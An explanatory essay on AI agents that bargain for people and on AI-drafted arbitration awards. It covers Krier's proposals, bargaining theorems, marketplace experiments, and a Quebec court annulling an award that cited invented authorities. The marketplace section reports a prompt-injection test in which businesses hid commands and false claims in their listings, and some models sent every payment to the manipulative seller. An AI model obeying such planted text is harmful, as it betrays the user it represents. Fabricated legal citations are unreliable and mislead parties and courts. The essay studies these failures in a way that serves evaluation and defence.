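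The example assumes that the residents have a right to clean air. If instead the delivery company had a right to use the street, the residents would have to pay it at least $3 to take the detour. A family that would refuse $4 to put up with the fumes may not have $3 to spare. Krier acknowledges this problem and calls the first allocation of rights a constitutional choice. Krier proposes starting from the rights courts have already established and changing them through democratic politics.

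### What agents cannot settle by bargaining

Krier places three nested limits on an agent. The outermost is the law, so an agent may not help with fraud or hire a killer. Within the law, the company that provides the agent can set its own terms and refuse some tasks. Within those terms, the user decides what the agent should pursue. Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal, because users would quickly identify an agent that served somebody else and switch to another. This depends on users being able to recognize a disloyal agent, and an experiment at Anthropic, described below, gives some reason to doubt that they can.

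The state would still define property rights, enforce agreements and criminal law, and prevent catastrophes. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then doesn't pay, for example, a court must be able to make it pay. Nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a deadly pathogen, and Krier does not think any price should make such an act permissible.

A government can also break its own promises, because no higher authority can enforce them. Krier hopes that public records of offers would make bribery and expropriation easier to spot, and suggests automating audits and some dispute resolution. Somebody outside the government would still need the power to act on the findings.

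Krier also wants some questions to go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, regardless of wealth. He gives the character of a neighbourhood as an example, but then describes a developer who wins residents' consent by paying them. The choice between a vote and a sale can determine who wins, so people would need a legitimate way to make it before their agents started negotiating.

### A club in which honesty doesn't always pay

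If a developer needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, any one of them can hold out for an enormous sum. Krier proposes a voluntary bargaining club to solve this. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these minimums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner receives the same payment. Krier argues that owners then do best by reporting their true minimums, since exaggerating can make the deal fail but can't increase the exaggerator's payment.

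The owner whose number sets the price is an exception. Suppose three owners have minimums of $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the club pays each the highest minimum. If all three are honest, the developer pays $90,000. But if the developer is willing to pay $120,000, the third owner can enter $40,000 instead, and the deal still goes through. Each owner then receives $10,000 more.

Exaggerating is riskier if the third owner doesn't know the developer's limit. However, being honest brings this owner no gain at all, because it means accepting 30 for something worth 30. Suppose the developer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 180, and the other two owners are honest. The third owner's prospects are then:

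| Minimum entered | Total price | Chance of a deal | Owner's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 75% | 0 |
| 40 | 120 | 50% | 5 |
| 45 | 135 | 37.5% | 5.6 |
| 50 | 150 | 25% | 5 |

The owner does best by entering 45, which halves the chance of a deal. Yet the building is always worth at least 60 to the developer, enough to cover the three true minimums.

Under another rule, the club would pay each owner the most they could have asked for without stopping the deal, and every owner would do best by being honest. With a developer who will pay 120, those payments are 70, 80 and 90, a total of 240, so somebody else would have to contribute the other 120.

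Krier suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, to discourage exaggeration. In this example, a tax of 5 percent lowers the owner's best claim only from 45 to 44. A tax of 75 percent would lower it to 30, but the owner would then do better to leave the club. Krier would also make any group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out, such as those who would have paid lower rents. That would discourage holdouts, but an owner who has to pay to refuse is no longer free to refuse in the Foresight Institute's sense.

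### Why hidden information still has a cost

The club's difficulty has a more general cause. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only the range of values it might have for the other. The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. The paper proves that no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider adds money or one side must sometimes take part despite expecting to lose.

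The theorem applies even when bargaining is fast and free, as when two AI agents exchange a million messages at no charge. A buyer gains by seeming less eager and a seller by seeming more reluctant, so an agent loyal to its user will do the same. Rules can reward honesty, but the rewards needed add up to more than the trade produces.

Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out an example in which the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3, so making every worthwhile sale would yield an average gain of 1/6. Under the best feasible rules, a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This happens with probability 9/32, and the average gap is then 1/2, so the average gain is 9/64, about 84 percent of the maximum. The buyer and seller miss about 44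 percent of worthwhile sales, all with gains below 1/4.

A simple game achieves this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.5 does best to ask for about 0.58, while a buyer who values it at 0.7 does best to offer 0.55. They don't trade, though a sale would have created a gain of 0.2. Making every worthwhile sale go through would take an outside subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as much as the total gain from those sales.

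An 84 percent share is far better than nothing, which is what people get when bargaining is too expensive to attempt. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that full efficiency is sometimes possible if traders dislike risk or if their wealth affects what they will pay. The loss also shrinks in ordinary markets, where many buyers and sellers compete.

Buyers and sellers can realize more of the gains from trade when they know less about their own values. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, considered a buyer who learns only whether their value is above 1/3 and a seller who learns only whether theirs is below 2/3. If they trade at a price of 1/2 whenever both conditions hold, they achieve 88.9 percent of the possible gains. Finer categories raise this to about 97.5 percent. But a buyer who knew that the object was worth only 0.4 to them would refuse to pay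 0.5. The method therefore works only if buyers and sellers don't know their exact values, whereas Krier wants agents to learn people's preferences as precisely as possible.

Deals that need everyone's consent are much harder to reach. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if people's values are private and independent, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. With hundreds of owners, one owner's answer rarely decides the outcome, so each can exaggerate with little risk. Krier's developer faces this problem, but the delivery truck may avoid the worst of it because it can choose between streets that compete for its payment.

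The initial allocation of rights therefore affects the outcome as well as who gets paid. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, found that under similar assumptions even the most efficient bargaining is biased towards leaving things as they are. Too few buildings will go up if residents start with a right to block them, and too many if developers start with a right to build.

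### Agents that take the first offer

These theorems describe traders who pursue their own interests without mistakes, and AI agents don't always do that. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant market, a customer might want one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the dishes' average price, and any other order was worth nothing. If that average price was $20, an agent that paid $18 for a suitable order earned its customer $22. If the customer wanted live music and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the $18.

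When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the greatest possible benefit for customers. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the stronger models still did better than a simple rule that picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores its amenities.

The agents made worse decisions when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on their lists.

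The agents also strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time and rarely choosing the third. This usually gave the fastest business a ten- to thirtyfold advantage. In the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third contractor's 13.3 percent. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor early offer. If so, businesses would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food. A marketplace could remove this incentive by holding all offers until a deadline and showing them together.

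In another test, businesses put false or manipulative text in their descriptions. Some invented awards or reviews, and others claimed that their competitors' food was unsafe. The most direct attack was prompt injection, which hides commands to the AI in ordinary text, such as an instruction to always choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually all of the manipulation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent every payment to the manipulative business.

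Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are out of date. The differences between models may matter for longer, because people with older or cheaper agents could be vulnerable to tricks that don't work on other people's agents.

### Claude agents trading for Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each employee received a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled in Slack, a workplace messaging system, without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees exchanged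 the goods in person.

Anthropic ran the market four times, though only one run determined who got what. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees didn't know which model represented them. Because the same people offered the same goods in every run, Anthropic could estimate how much the choice of model mattered:

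| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average item sold for about $20, so the price differences are roughly 12 or 13 percent. In the clearest example, the same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

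Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. An employee would have needed a better model, rather than firmer instructions, to get a better deal.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, showed little sign of noticing. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, compared with 4.05 for deals by Opus agents. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This group is too small to rule out that people noticed a modest difference. But even a careful user would find it hard to judge an agent from a single market, because they can't see what price a better agent would have got. This is a problem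 for Krier's claim that users will quickly abandon bad agents, and it also makes it hard for people to complain.

The employees volunteered, knew one another and had little reason to cheat. A market of strangers or companies could be more adversarial. Anthropic also didn't run a version in which people bargained for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people represented by Haiku did worse than they would have on their own. In a survey afterwards, 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

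### Do stronger agents always win?

*When LLM Agents Negotiate (2026)* studied agents bargaining over supplies for a shop, with each side keeping some information private. More capable models tended to produce a more even split of the gains, and did not necessarily get the buyer a better deal. The split also depended on which company had developed the model. The researchers then tripled the profit margin at stake, from 30 to 90, using three OpenAI models. The agents remained about as good at finding efficient deals, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on one particular margin.

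Patience may explain part of the difference between models. *TERMS-Bench (2026)* compared 13 of them as negotiators against counterparts that responded to each model in nearly the same way, at least in the early rounds. When selling and making the opening offer, Doubao 2.0 Pro finished in an average of 2.14 rounds and scored 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of how much of the gain it captured. Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.39 rounds and GLM 5.1 took 5.03, and both scored at least 0.75. A buyer may not mind paying slightly more for lunch to get a quick answer, but would probably want a more patient agent when buying a house.

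These results don't contradict *Project Deal*, since the tasks and models differed. They suggest that buying the most powerful model is not a reliable way to win, and that a general capability score may be a poor predictor of how well an agent will represent someone. However, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure (2026)* cites several other early studies in which people with weaker agents lost out. Wealthier people could come to dominate others by buying stronger agents.

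Krier proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to everyone, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. He expects agents to become so cheap that a billionaire's will be no better than anyone else's, as has happened with phones. But a phone works equally well whatever phone the other person has, while in a price negotiation one side's gain is the other's loss. If extra computing power makes an agent bargain better, the rich will have a reason to keep buying more of it.

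Another proposal is to certify agents and let them deal only with others of similar ability. That could work when one person sells a bicycle to another. It would help less when someone with a basic agent needs insurance and every insurer has an excellent one. An assessment of agent markets should also compare them with today's markets, in which companies negotiate with professional help and most customers have none. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could reduce the power that online platforms now have over their users.

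### Who controls the agent

People seem to prefer AI that advises them to AI that bargains for them, even when the latter works better. In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. In one game, an AI adviser suggested moves. In another, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and in the third, a delegate bargained without further input. All three used the same kind of AI, which was better than people at these games. About 44 percent of players preferred the adviser and only 19 percent the delegate, but groups significantly increased their total gains only when they could use the delegate. The adviser and coach helped less because people changed, overrode or ignored many of the AI's suggestions.

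Asking people to approve each deal therefore reduces the group's gains, but the loss may usually be smaller than it was in this study. The games had known payoffs, so the researchers could tell when a player was wrong to ignore the AI. In ordinary life, a person who overrules an agent may know something the agent doesn't, for example that they already own the snowboard. Larger gains for the group also don't mean that every member was better off.

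Who supplies the agent may matter more than how much freedom it has. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. A person's own agent can compare several shops and carry its user's preferences between them. An online shop's agent may work more smoothly there because it has better access to data, but it could also steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. Platforms could also shut out other agents. Krier's competition between providers would then protect customers less, because they couldn't leave a disloyal agent without leaving the shop as well.

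The law is also unsettled on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. For a bad purchase, it could be the user who delegated it or the company that built or deployed the agent. A 2024 European Union directive extends product liability to software and its updates, which could help people harmed by a faulty agent. An agent that bargains badly is a harder case, since a human negotiator can also make a poor deal without being at fault.

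People may also be prejudiced against the agents they deal with. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining (2026)* reports that people tend to be less generous towards AI counterparts in experimental games. The study had 2,234 people bargain in 776 groups and presented some of them to their opponents as AIs, which separates the effect of the label from any difference in how an AI bargains. The researchers predicted a smaller disadvantage for players described as representing a human than for those described as acting for themselves.

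### The economists' case, and the value of some friction

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to benefit consumers most where companies now profit from people's mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit their usage, and an agent could easily find them a cheaper one. Agents can also negotiate with many sellers at once and start months in advance, because they lose very little by waiting. They can also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may not want to ask about maternity leave in case the employer draws conclusions, but if every applicant's agent asked every permitted question, asking would reveal nothing about the applicant.

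Agents could also make better forms of market practical. In a procedure called deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best and reject the rest, who then apply to their next choice, and this continues until there are no more rejections. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. Unlike members of Krier's bargaining club, applicants can't gain by misstating their preferences. But they may have to rank thousands of jobs. Few people could do that, though an agent might be able to do it for them after a conversation.

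The effect of AI agents on prices is less certain. Large price differences between sellers persisted after the internet made comparison easy, though many economists had expected prices to become similar. Sellers may respond to agents by making prices more confusing, or by using what agents reveal to charge each customer as much as they will pay. AI sellers might also learn to keep prices high together.

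Agents that make it easier to act can make a market work worse, even if every agent is loyal. A reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful because a person's willingness to bear them tells others something, and gave job applications as an example. Suppose writing a good application takes $20 worth of effort. Ten well-suited candidates value applying at $50, and ninety unsuitable ones value it at $10. Only the ten apply, so the employer learns a great deal from the fact that someone applied. If an agent can write the application with no effort from the candidate, all one hundred apply. The employer has ten times as many applications to read, and the well-suited candidates become harder to find.

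Shahidi and colleagues report that this kind of congestion is already a problem for employers and expect platforms to respond with charges or other limits. In the example, a fee of $20 would again leave only the ten suitable applicants. But a fee selects different people than effort does. An unemployed applicant may have plenty of time and no money, and a rich one might pay the fee a hundred times without being interested in any particular job.

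Limiting everyone to ten applications a month would avoid favouring the rich, and each application would show that the applicant had chosen that job over others. But a person could get around the limit by having agents apply under several names, so the platform would have to check that each applicant was a different human. One existing method scans people's irises. Applicants would have to give up some privacy to make their applications informative again.

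## AI-drafted decisions in arbitration and courts

Agents that bargain for people will sometimes end up in disputes. One way to settle them is arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit. The parties agree to let a neutral person, the arbitrator, decide the matter, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. Companies often put this agreement in their contracts before any dispute arises.

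An arbitration award is usually final. A court can set it aside for a few serious defects, such as bias, but generally can't correct it just because the arbitrator misread the law. If an AI drafts the award, the losing party has fewer ways to correct a mistake than it would have after a trial. AI drafting is attractive because it could make arbitration cheaper. Many small claims aren't worth arbitrating at present prices, and cheaper arbitration could also make it safer to deal with strangers.

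### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a US nonprofit founded in 1926, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration body had previously used AI to generate awards. The name is somewhat misleading, because a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and signs the award.

The launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), restricted the tool to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. In a typical case, a subcontractor might claim $40,000 for extra work that the main contractor says nobody approved. Both sides must agree to use the tool. Otherwise the case goes through the Association's ordinary process.

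The Association trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports over 1,500 awards, while two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. Because parties can rarely appeal an award, the awards show what arbitrators decided, but not whether a higher court would have agreed.

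The process under the Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its *AI Arbitrator* web page is roughly as follows:

| Stage | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Nothing yet | The claimant pays $2,500, and the other side has 10 business days to agree to the process |
| Submissions | Summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | Each side uploads its arguments and evidence, then checks the summaries |
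| Case summary | Writes an account of the dispute with a timeline and a list of key issues | Both sides comment, and the arbitrator receives the comments |
| Analysis | Analyses the key issues | The arbitrator edits the list of issues and comments on the analysis |
| Award | Drafts an award with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft, then signs it |

The AI also selects the human arbitrator from the Association's list. Either party can object to an arbitrator who seems biased or careless.

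The parties' check can catch errors of fact. If the AI's summary dates the subcontractor's notice 5 March but the letter is dated 5 May, the contractor can point this out. But the parties don't see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. If the AI misreads the contract's 30-day notice requirement as 90 days, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes final. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments, so the arbitrator has little time to rework the draft.

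After the award, the parties have ten business days to request corrections of clerical errors and miscalculations. The arbitrator can correct $14,000 to $41,000 if the digits were swapped by mistake, but can't reconsider who should have won. Parties who want to try the process without the risk of being bound by a wrong decision can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

### Claimed savings and the missing count of cases

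The Association says its tool cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent and reaches a result 20 to 25 percent faster. These figures can't originally have come from completed live cases, because *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, which the Association published three weeks before the launch, already gave the same range for time and "35% or greater" for cost, and attributed them to early testing. The Association's current page doesn't give a baseline in dollars or explain whether the savings include lawyers' fees.

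The Association has also said that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75 (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026). If the ends of the two ranges correspond, that is a reduction of 40 to 50 percent, about twice the other figure. Either reduction would require the parties to act quickly, because the rules allow 10 business days for the respondent to agree and another 10 for each of three rounds of submissions. Parties who use all of this time take eight weeks before the arbitrator receives their comments on the case summary.

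The tool was slow to attract cases. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. A brief Trend Hunter report, *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), described a first case as under way that month. The Association has since opened the tool to commercial disputes, again only between two parties and without witnesses. Its page now refers to "early results" but doesn't give the number of cases or awards, or how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts. How often they do so would be better evidence of the drafts' quality than a figure for speed.

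Once a dispute has begun, one side might refuse because it benefits from delay. A contractor who owes $40,000 and can earn 8 percent a year on the money gains about $270 for each month he waits. The Association also offers a simulator that predicts the outcome from one party's documents, hoping to make people more comfortable with the tool. But a party that expects to lose after using the simulator has a new reason to prefer a different process.

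### An award with invented authorities

A Canadian court set aside an arbitration award after the arbitrator seemed to rely on AI without the parties' agreement. This was apparently the first time a court had set aside an AI-drafted award, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog.

The dispute involved Osman, a company that runs a residence for adults who need care. It signed two contracts with a Montreal health authority in August 2019, but the first resident did not arrive until July 2022. Osman wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the time in between, when it had beds available but received no payment. The authority gave what it called its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement gave Osman or ARIHQ, an association of such residences, 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one in August 2024.

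The arbitrator held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late. ARIHQ and Osman then asked the Superior Court of Quebec to annul the award. Justice Martin Sheehan annulled it on 22 April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), but accepted only one of their two arguments.

Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day limit broke Quebec law, which gives people three years to sue for breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. He reasoned that a court may annul an award on grounds of public policy only if the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles, so an arbitrator's misreading of the law is not enough. The 90-day limit was also a deadline for giving notice rather than for starting a case, and Quebec's Court of Appeal had already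 upheld a 120-day notice period in a construction dispute.

The successful argument was that the arbitrator had departed from the agreed procedure by handing part of his decision to an AI. The evidence came from his footnotes, which cited a legal article that nobody could find and three court decisions that didn't exist. The reference numbers for those decisions led to unrelated cases. A Quebec legal information service confirmed that an arbitration award he cited didn't exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, but the arbitrator had described a 30-day limit in a contract.

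The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan answered that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied on no legal authorities except the invented ones, and all the others appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments. Sheehan inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

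The original result may have been correct, because the real decision on the 120-day notice period supported the arbitrator's conclusion better than anything he cited. Osman therefore won a new arbitration rather than the money it wanted, and it could lose again for the same reason. Sheehan thought the invented sources still mattered because they were central to the award, so a proper check might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

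Sheehan's inference is open to question. Invented citations show that the arbitrator didn't verify his sources, but he could have decided the case himself after the hearing and then asked a chatbot to find support. Sheehan's best answer is that writing reasons is part of deciding. Judges who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. An arbitrator who leaves the justification to an AI loses that check, even if the first impression was his own.

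### Where help becomes delegation

Sheehan did not ban AI. Arbitrators may consult colleagues and use research assistants, clerks, translators and help with citations. Others can take part in drafting as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the reasons. Arbitrators may not hand over the decision or let someone else take control of the reasons. An award could also survive if the use of AI was minimal or affected only a less important issue.

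The health authority had cited cases in which Canada's Federal Court let visa decisions stand even though immigration officers had used Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' information in a spreadsheet. Sheehan considered these cases irrelevant because the evidence showed that the officers had made the decisions. Chinook reorganised the information but had no algorithm for deciding who should get a visa.

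The American Arbitration Association's tool falls between Chinook and the Quebec arbitrator's unchecked draft. Parties who choose it consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews and revises. Their consent matters because Sheehan objected that the arbitrator hadn't followed the procedure the parties agreed on. In Quebec the parties had chosen their arbitrator from a list of ten people and could expect that person to decide. Users of the Association's tool have accepted an AI draft, and even an arbitrator selected by AI.

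Consent does less to answer Sheehan's point about writing. An arbitrator who receives a finished draft doesn't have to build an argument, and may not discover that the obvious answer is wrong. The arbitrator could still work through the evidence before opening the draft, but the Association's process presents the AI's analysis first. Requiring the arbitrator to record a tentative decision before seeing the AI's would preserve more independent judgement but save less time.

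A stricter rule would be simpler to apply because no one would have to judge how much AI help is too much. In *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026), the lawyer Sara Blake says decision-makers should keep AI out of their reasons. This would rule out some harmless uses, such as asking an AI to make a clumsy paragraph easier to read, and people would still need a way to detect violations.

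### When no citation is invented

The Quebec arbitrator left unusually clear evidence that he relied on AI. If his software had checked every citation against a legal database, it could have removed that evidence, but he would have depended on the AI just as much. In *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, the legal news service Law360 asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance in such a case.

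One way to check whether an arbitrator reviews AI drafts carefully is to keep each draft and compare it with the signed award. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain a serious mistake and a careful arbitrator catches 80 percent of these, and so makes a serious correction in 8 percent of cases. A single award that matches its draft is then little evidence of carelessness, and a careful arbitrator would produce ten in a row 43 percent of the time. Fifty in a row would happen only about 1.5 percent of the time, which would be a good reason to investigate.

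Fifty unchanged drafts could also mean that the AI makes fewer mistakes than expected. A more direct test is to put known errors in the drafts for practice cases and see whether arbitrators find them. For example, a draft might overlook a letter that extended the deadline for a claim. If most arbitrators also miss the letter, their signatures offer little protection, however good the AI usually is. The practice cases would have to be indistinguishable from real ones, because arbitrators might read more carefully if they knew they were being tested.

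The losing party can't carry out either test. It has only one award, doesn't see the draft, and has agreed not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff as witnesses in court. It can request documents stored on the platform, but the Association decides which of them are confidential. The arbitrator and the Association can't be held liable for anything they do in the case. Arbitrators have long had similar protection, which makes it harder for losing parties to harass them. But this immunity also makes the Association's assurance that accountability "stays human" depend heavily on its own supervision.

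An independent auditor could compare drafts with final awards and publish how often arbitrators make substantial changes, without identifying the parties. This would also help protect the secrecy of deliberations, one of Sheehan's reasons for opposing delegation. The Association has a committee that oversees the tool's outputs, but a party that suspects its arbitrator merely signed the draft would trust an outside auditor more.

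### Whether a court would enforce the award

A US court might not have annulled the Quebec award. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, committed misconduct or exceeded their powers, but courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor who spoke to Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation would be enough on its own. A party would have to show something more, perhaps that the contract required a human decision and the arbitrator never made one.

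An early attempt to test this, *LaPaglia v. Valve*, failed for an unrelated reason. A customer of the video game company Valve accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, because the dispute raised no question of federal law and was worth less than the $75,000 the court would otherwise have required. This is discouraging for people with small claims, since cheap AI arbitration makes most sense for their disputes.

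The Quebec ruling may have more influence in other countries because its legal basis closely resembles a rule in the New York Convention, a treaty under which countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. That rule allows a court to refuse enforcement if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. According to Wolters Kluwer, most courts also want evidence that the defect was serious or affected the outcome. A well-supported award from an arbitrator who secretly relied on AI would therefore be harder to challenge than an award whose sources were all fictitious.

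An award that no human reviewed would be legally weaker. Amy Schmitz, another law professor who spoke to Bloomberg Government, thinks it is questionable whether US courts would have to enforce one, even if the parties had consented. This gives the Association a practical reason to keep a human signature. But a signature mainly protects the award from challenge, and it doesn't protect the parties unless the arbitrator has read the file.

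Lawmakers could settle part of the question. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton warned that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law, which limits how far states can interfere with arbitration. A milder rule would require arbitrators to disclose their use of AI, so that the losing party would at least know to ask about it.

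### Rules for judges

Letting an AI decide cases is harder to justify in court than in arbitration, because people who go to arbitration have agreed to it at some point, while defendants in court usually have no choice. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of September 2024 forbid judges to delegate their decisions to assistants, other people or computer programs, however capable. Sheehan relied on these guidelines in his ruling. In *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), the law firm BLG reads that ruling as guidance for judges as well as arbitrators.

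Lawyers have a lighter duty than judges. In 2023, the Superior Court of Quebec told lawyers to take legal sources only from reliable publishers and official websites, and to check AI-generated submissions carefully. A lawyer who cites an invented case can mislead the judge, but the judge and the other side have a chance to notice. If the judge's own decision cites an invented case, a party may have to appeal to have it corrected.

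In 2025, at least two US federal judges had to apologise and introduce new policies after issuing orders that contained AI-generated falsehoods, according to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a summary of an article in The Verge. Parties had a better chance of correcting these orders than they would have had in arbitration, because court decisions are usually public and open to appeal.

However, appeals are better at correcting wrong outcomes than at ensuring that a judge made the decision, so they do not necessarily discourage delegation. Sheehan pointed out that a higher court might uphold a correct decision even if the procedure was faulty. If a judge signed 100 AI-drafted rulings without reading them and 95 were right, appeals might correct the other five, if the losing parties could afford them, but the judge's failure to read the 95 could go unnoticed.

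### Do models decide as people do?

Careful reading by a human matters less if the AI already decides as a good judge would. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested whether it does, using an experiment that earlier researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in a fictional war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

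OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent and paid little attention to how sympathetic the defendant was. The human judges did the opposite. The comparison is rough because it had only about eight judges for each version of the case, and developers have since released much stronger models. It also doesn't establish who decided better, which may depend on whether one wants the law to treat similar cases alike or wants judges to soften harsh rules.

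A newer experiment used real disputes. Three people from Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with randomly selected crowdsourced jurors, describe it in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave AI models 99 claims by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. The claims concerned problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. The models received the same decision rules as the jurors who had originally decided the cases:

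| Model | Cases won by the customer, out of 99 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 |

The human jurors' results were closer to those of Opus 4.7 than to those of ChatGPT. This doesn't show that Opus 4.7 is more accurate, since the jurors weren't judges and may have been too generous to customers. The experiment is more informative about consistency. Opus 4.7 and its successor agreed in 88 of the 99 cases, but in ten of the 11 disagreements, a win for the customer became a win for the company. Of the 14 customers who won with Opus 4.7, only four would have won with its successor.

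One of these cases concerned a charge of about $60 on a card that the customer hadn't used since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim. Both are recognisable legal positions that a human arbitrator could hold, but when an AI model drafts the decisions, a software update could change the approach in thousands of cases overnight.

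This variety makes one of Sheehan's worries look dated. He wrote that computer programs are too rigid for decisions that require discretion, because they follow a fixed logic towards a predetermined result. This describes older software better than language models. The Lemon cases suggest a different problem, that the choice of model can favour one side.

The Kleros team proposes lists of approved models, disclosure of the exact version used, a right to object to a model, and panels of several models. Its support for panels fits Kleros's business, but its own figures give a reason for caution. If the three models in the table voted together, the customer could win at most seven cases. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 both favoured the customer in four cases, and ChatGPT's three votes for the customer could create a majority in at most three more. Voting can cancel out opposite leanings, but here it would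 mostly preserve the models' shared tendency to favour the company over the customer.

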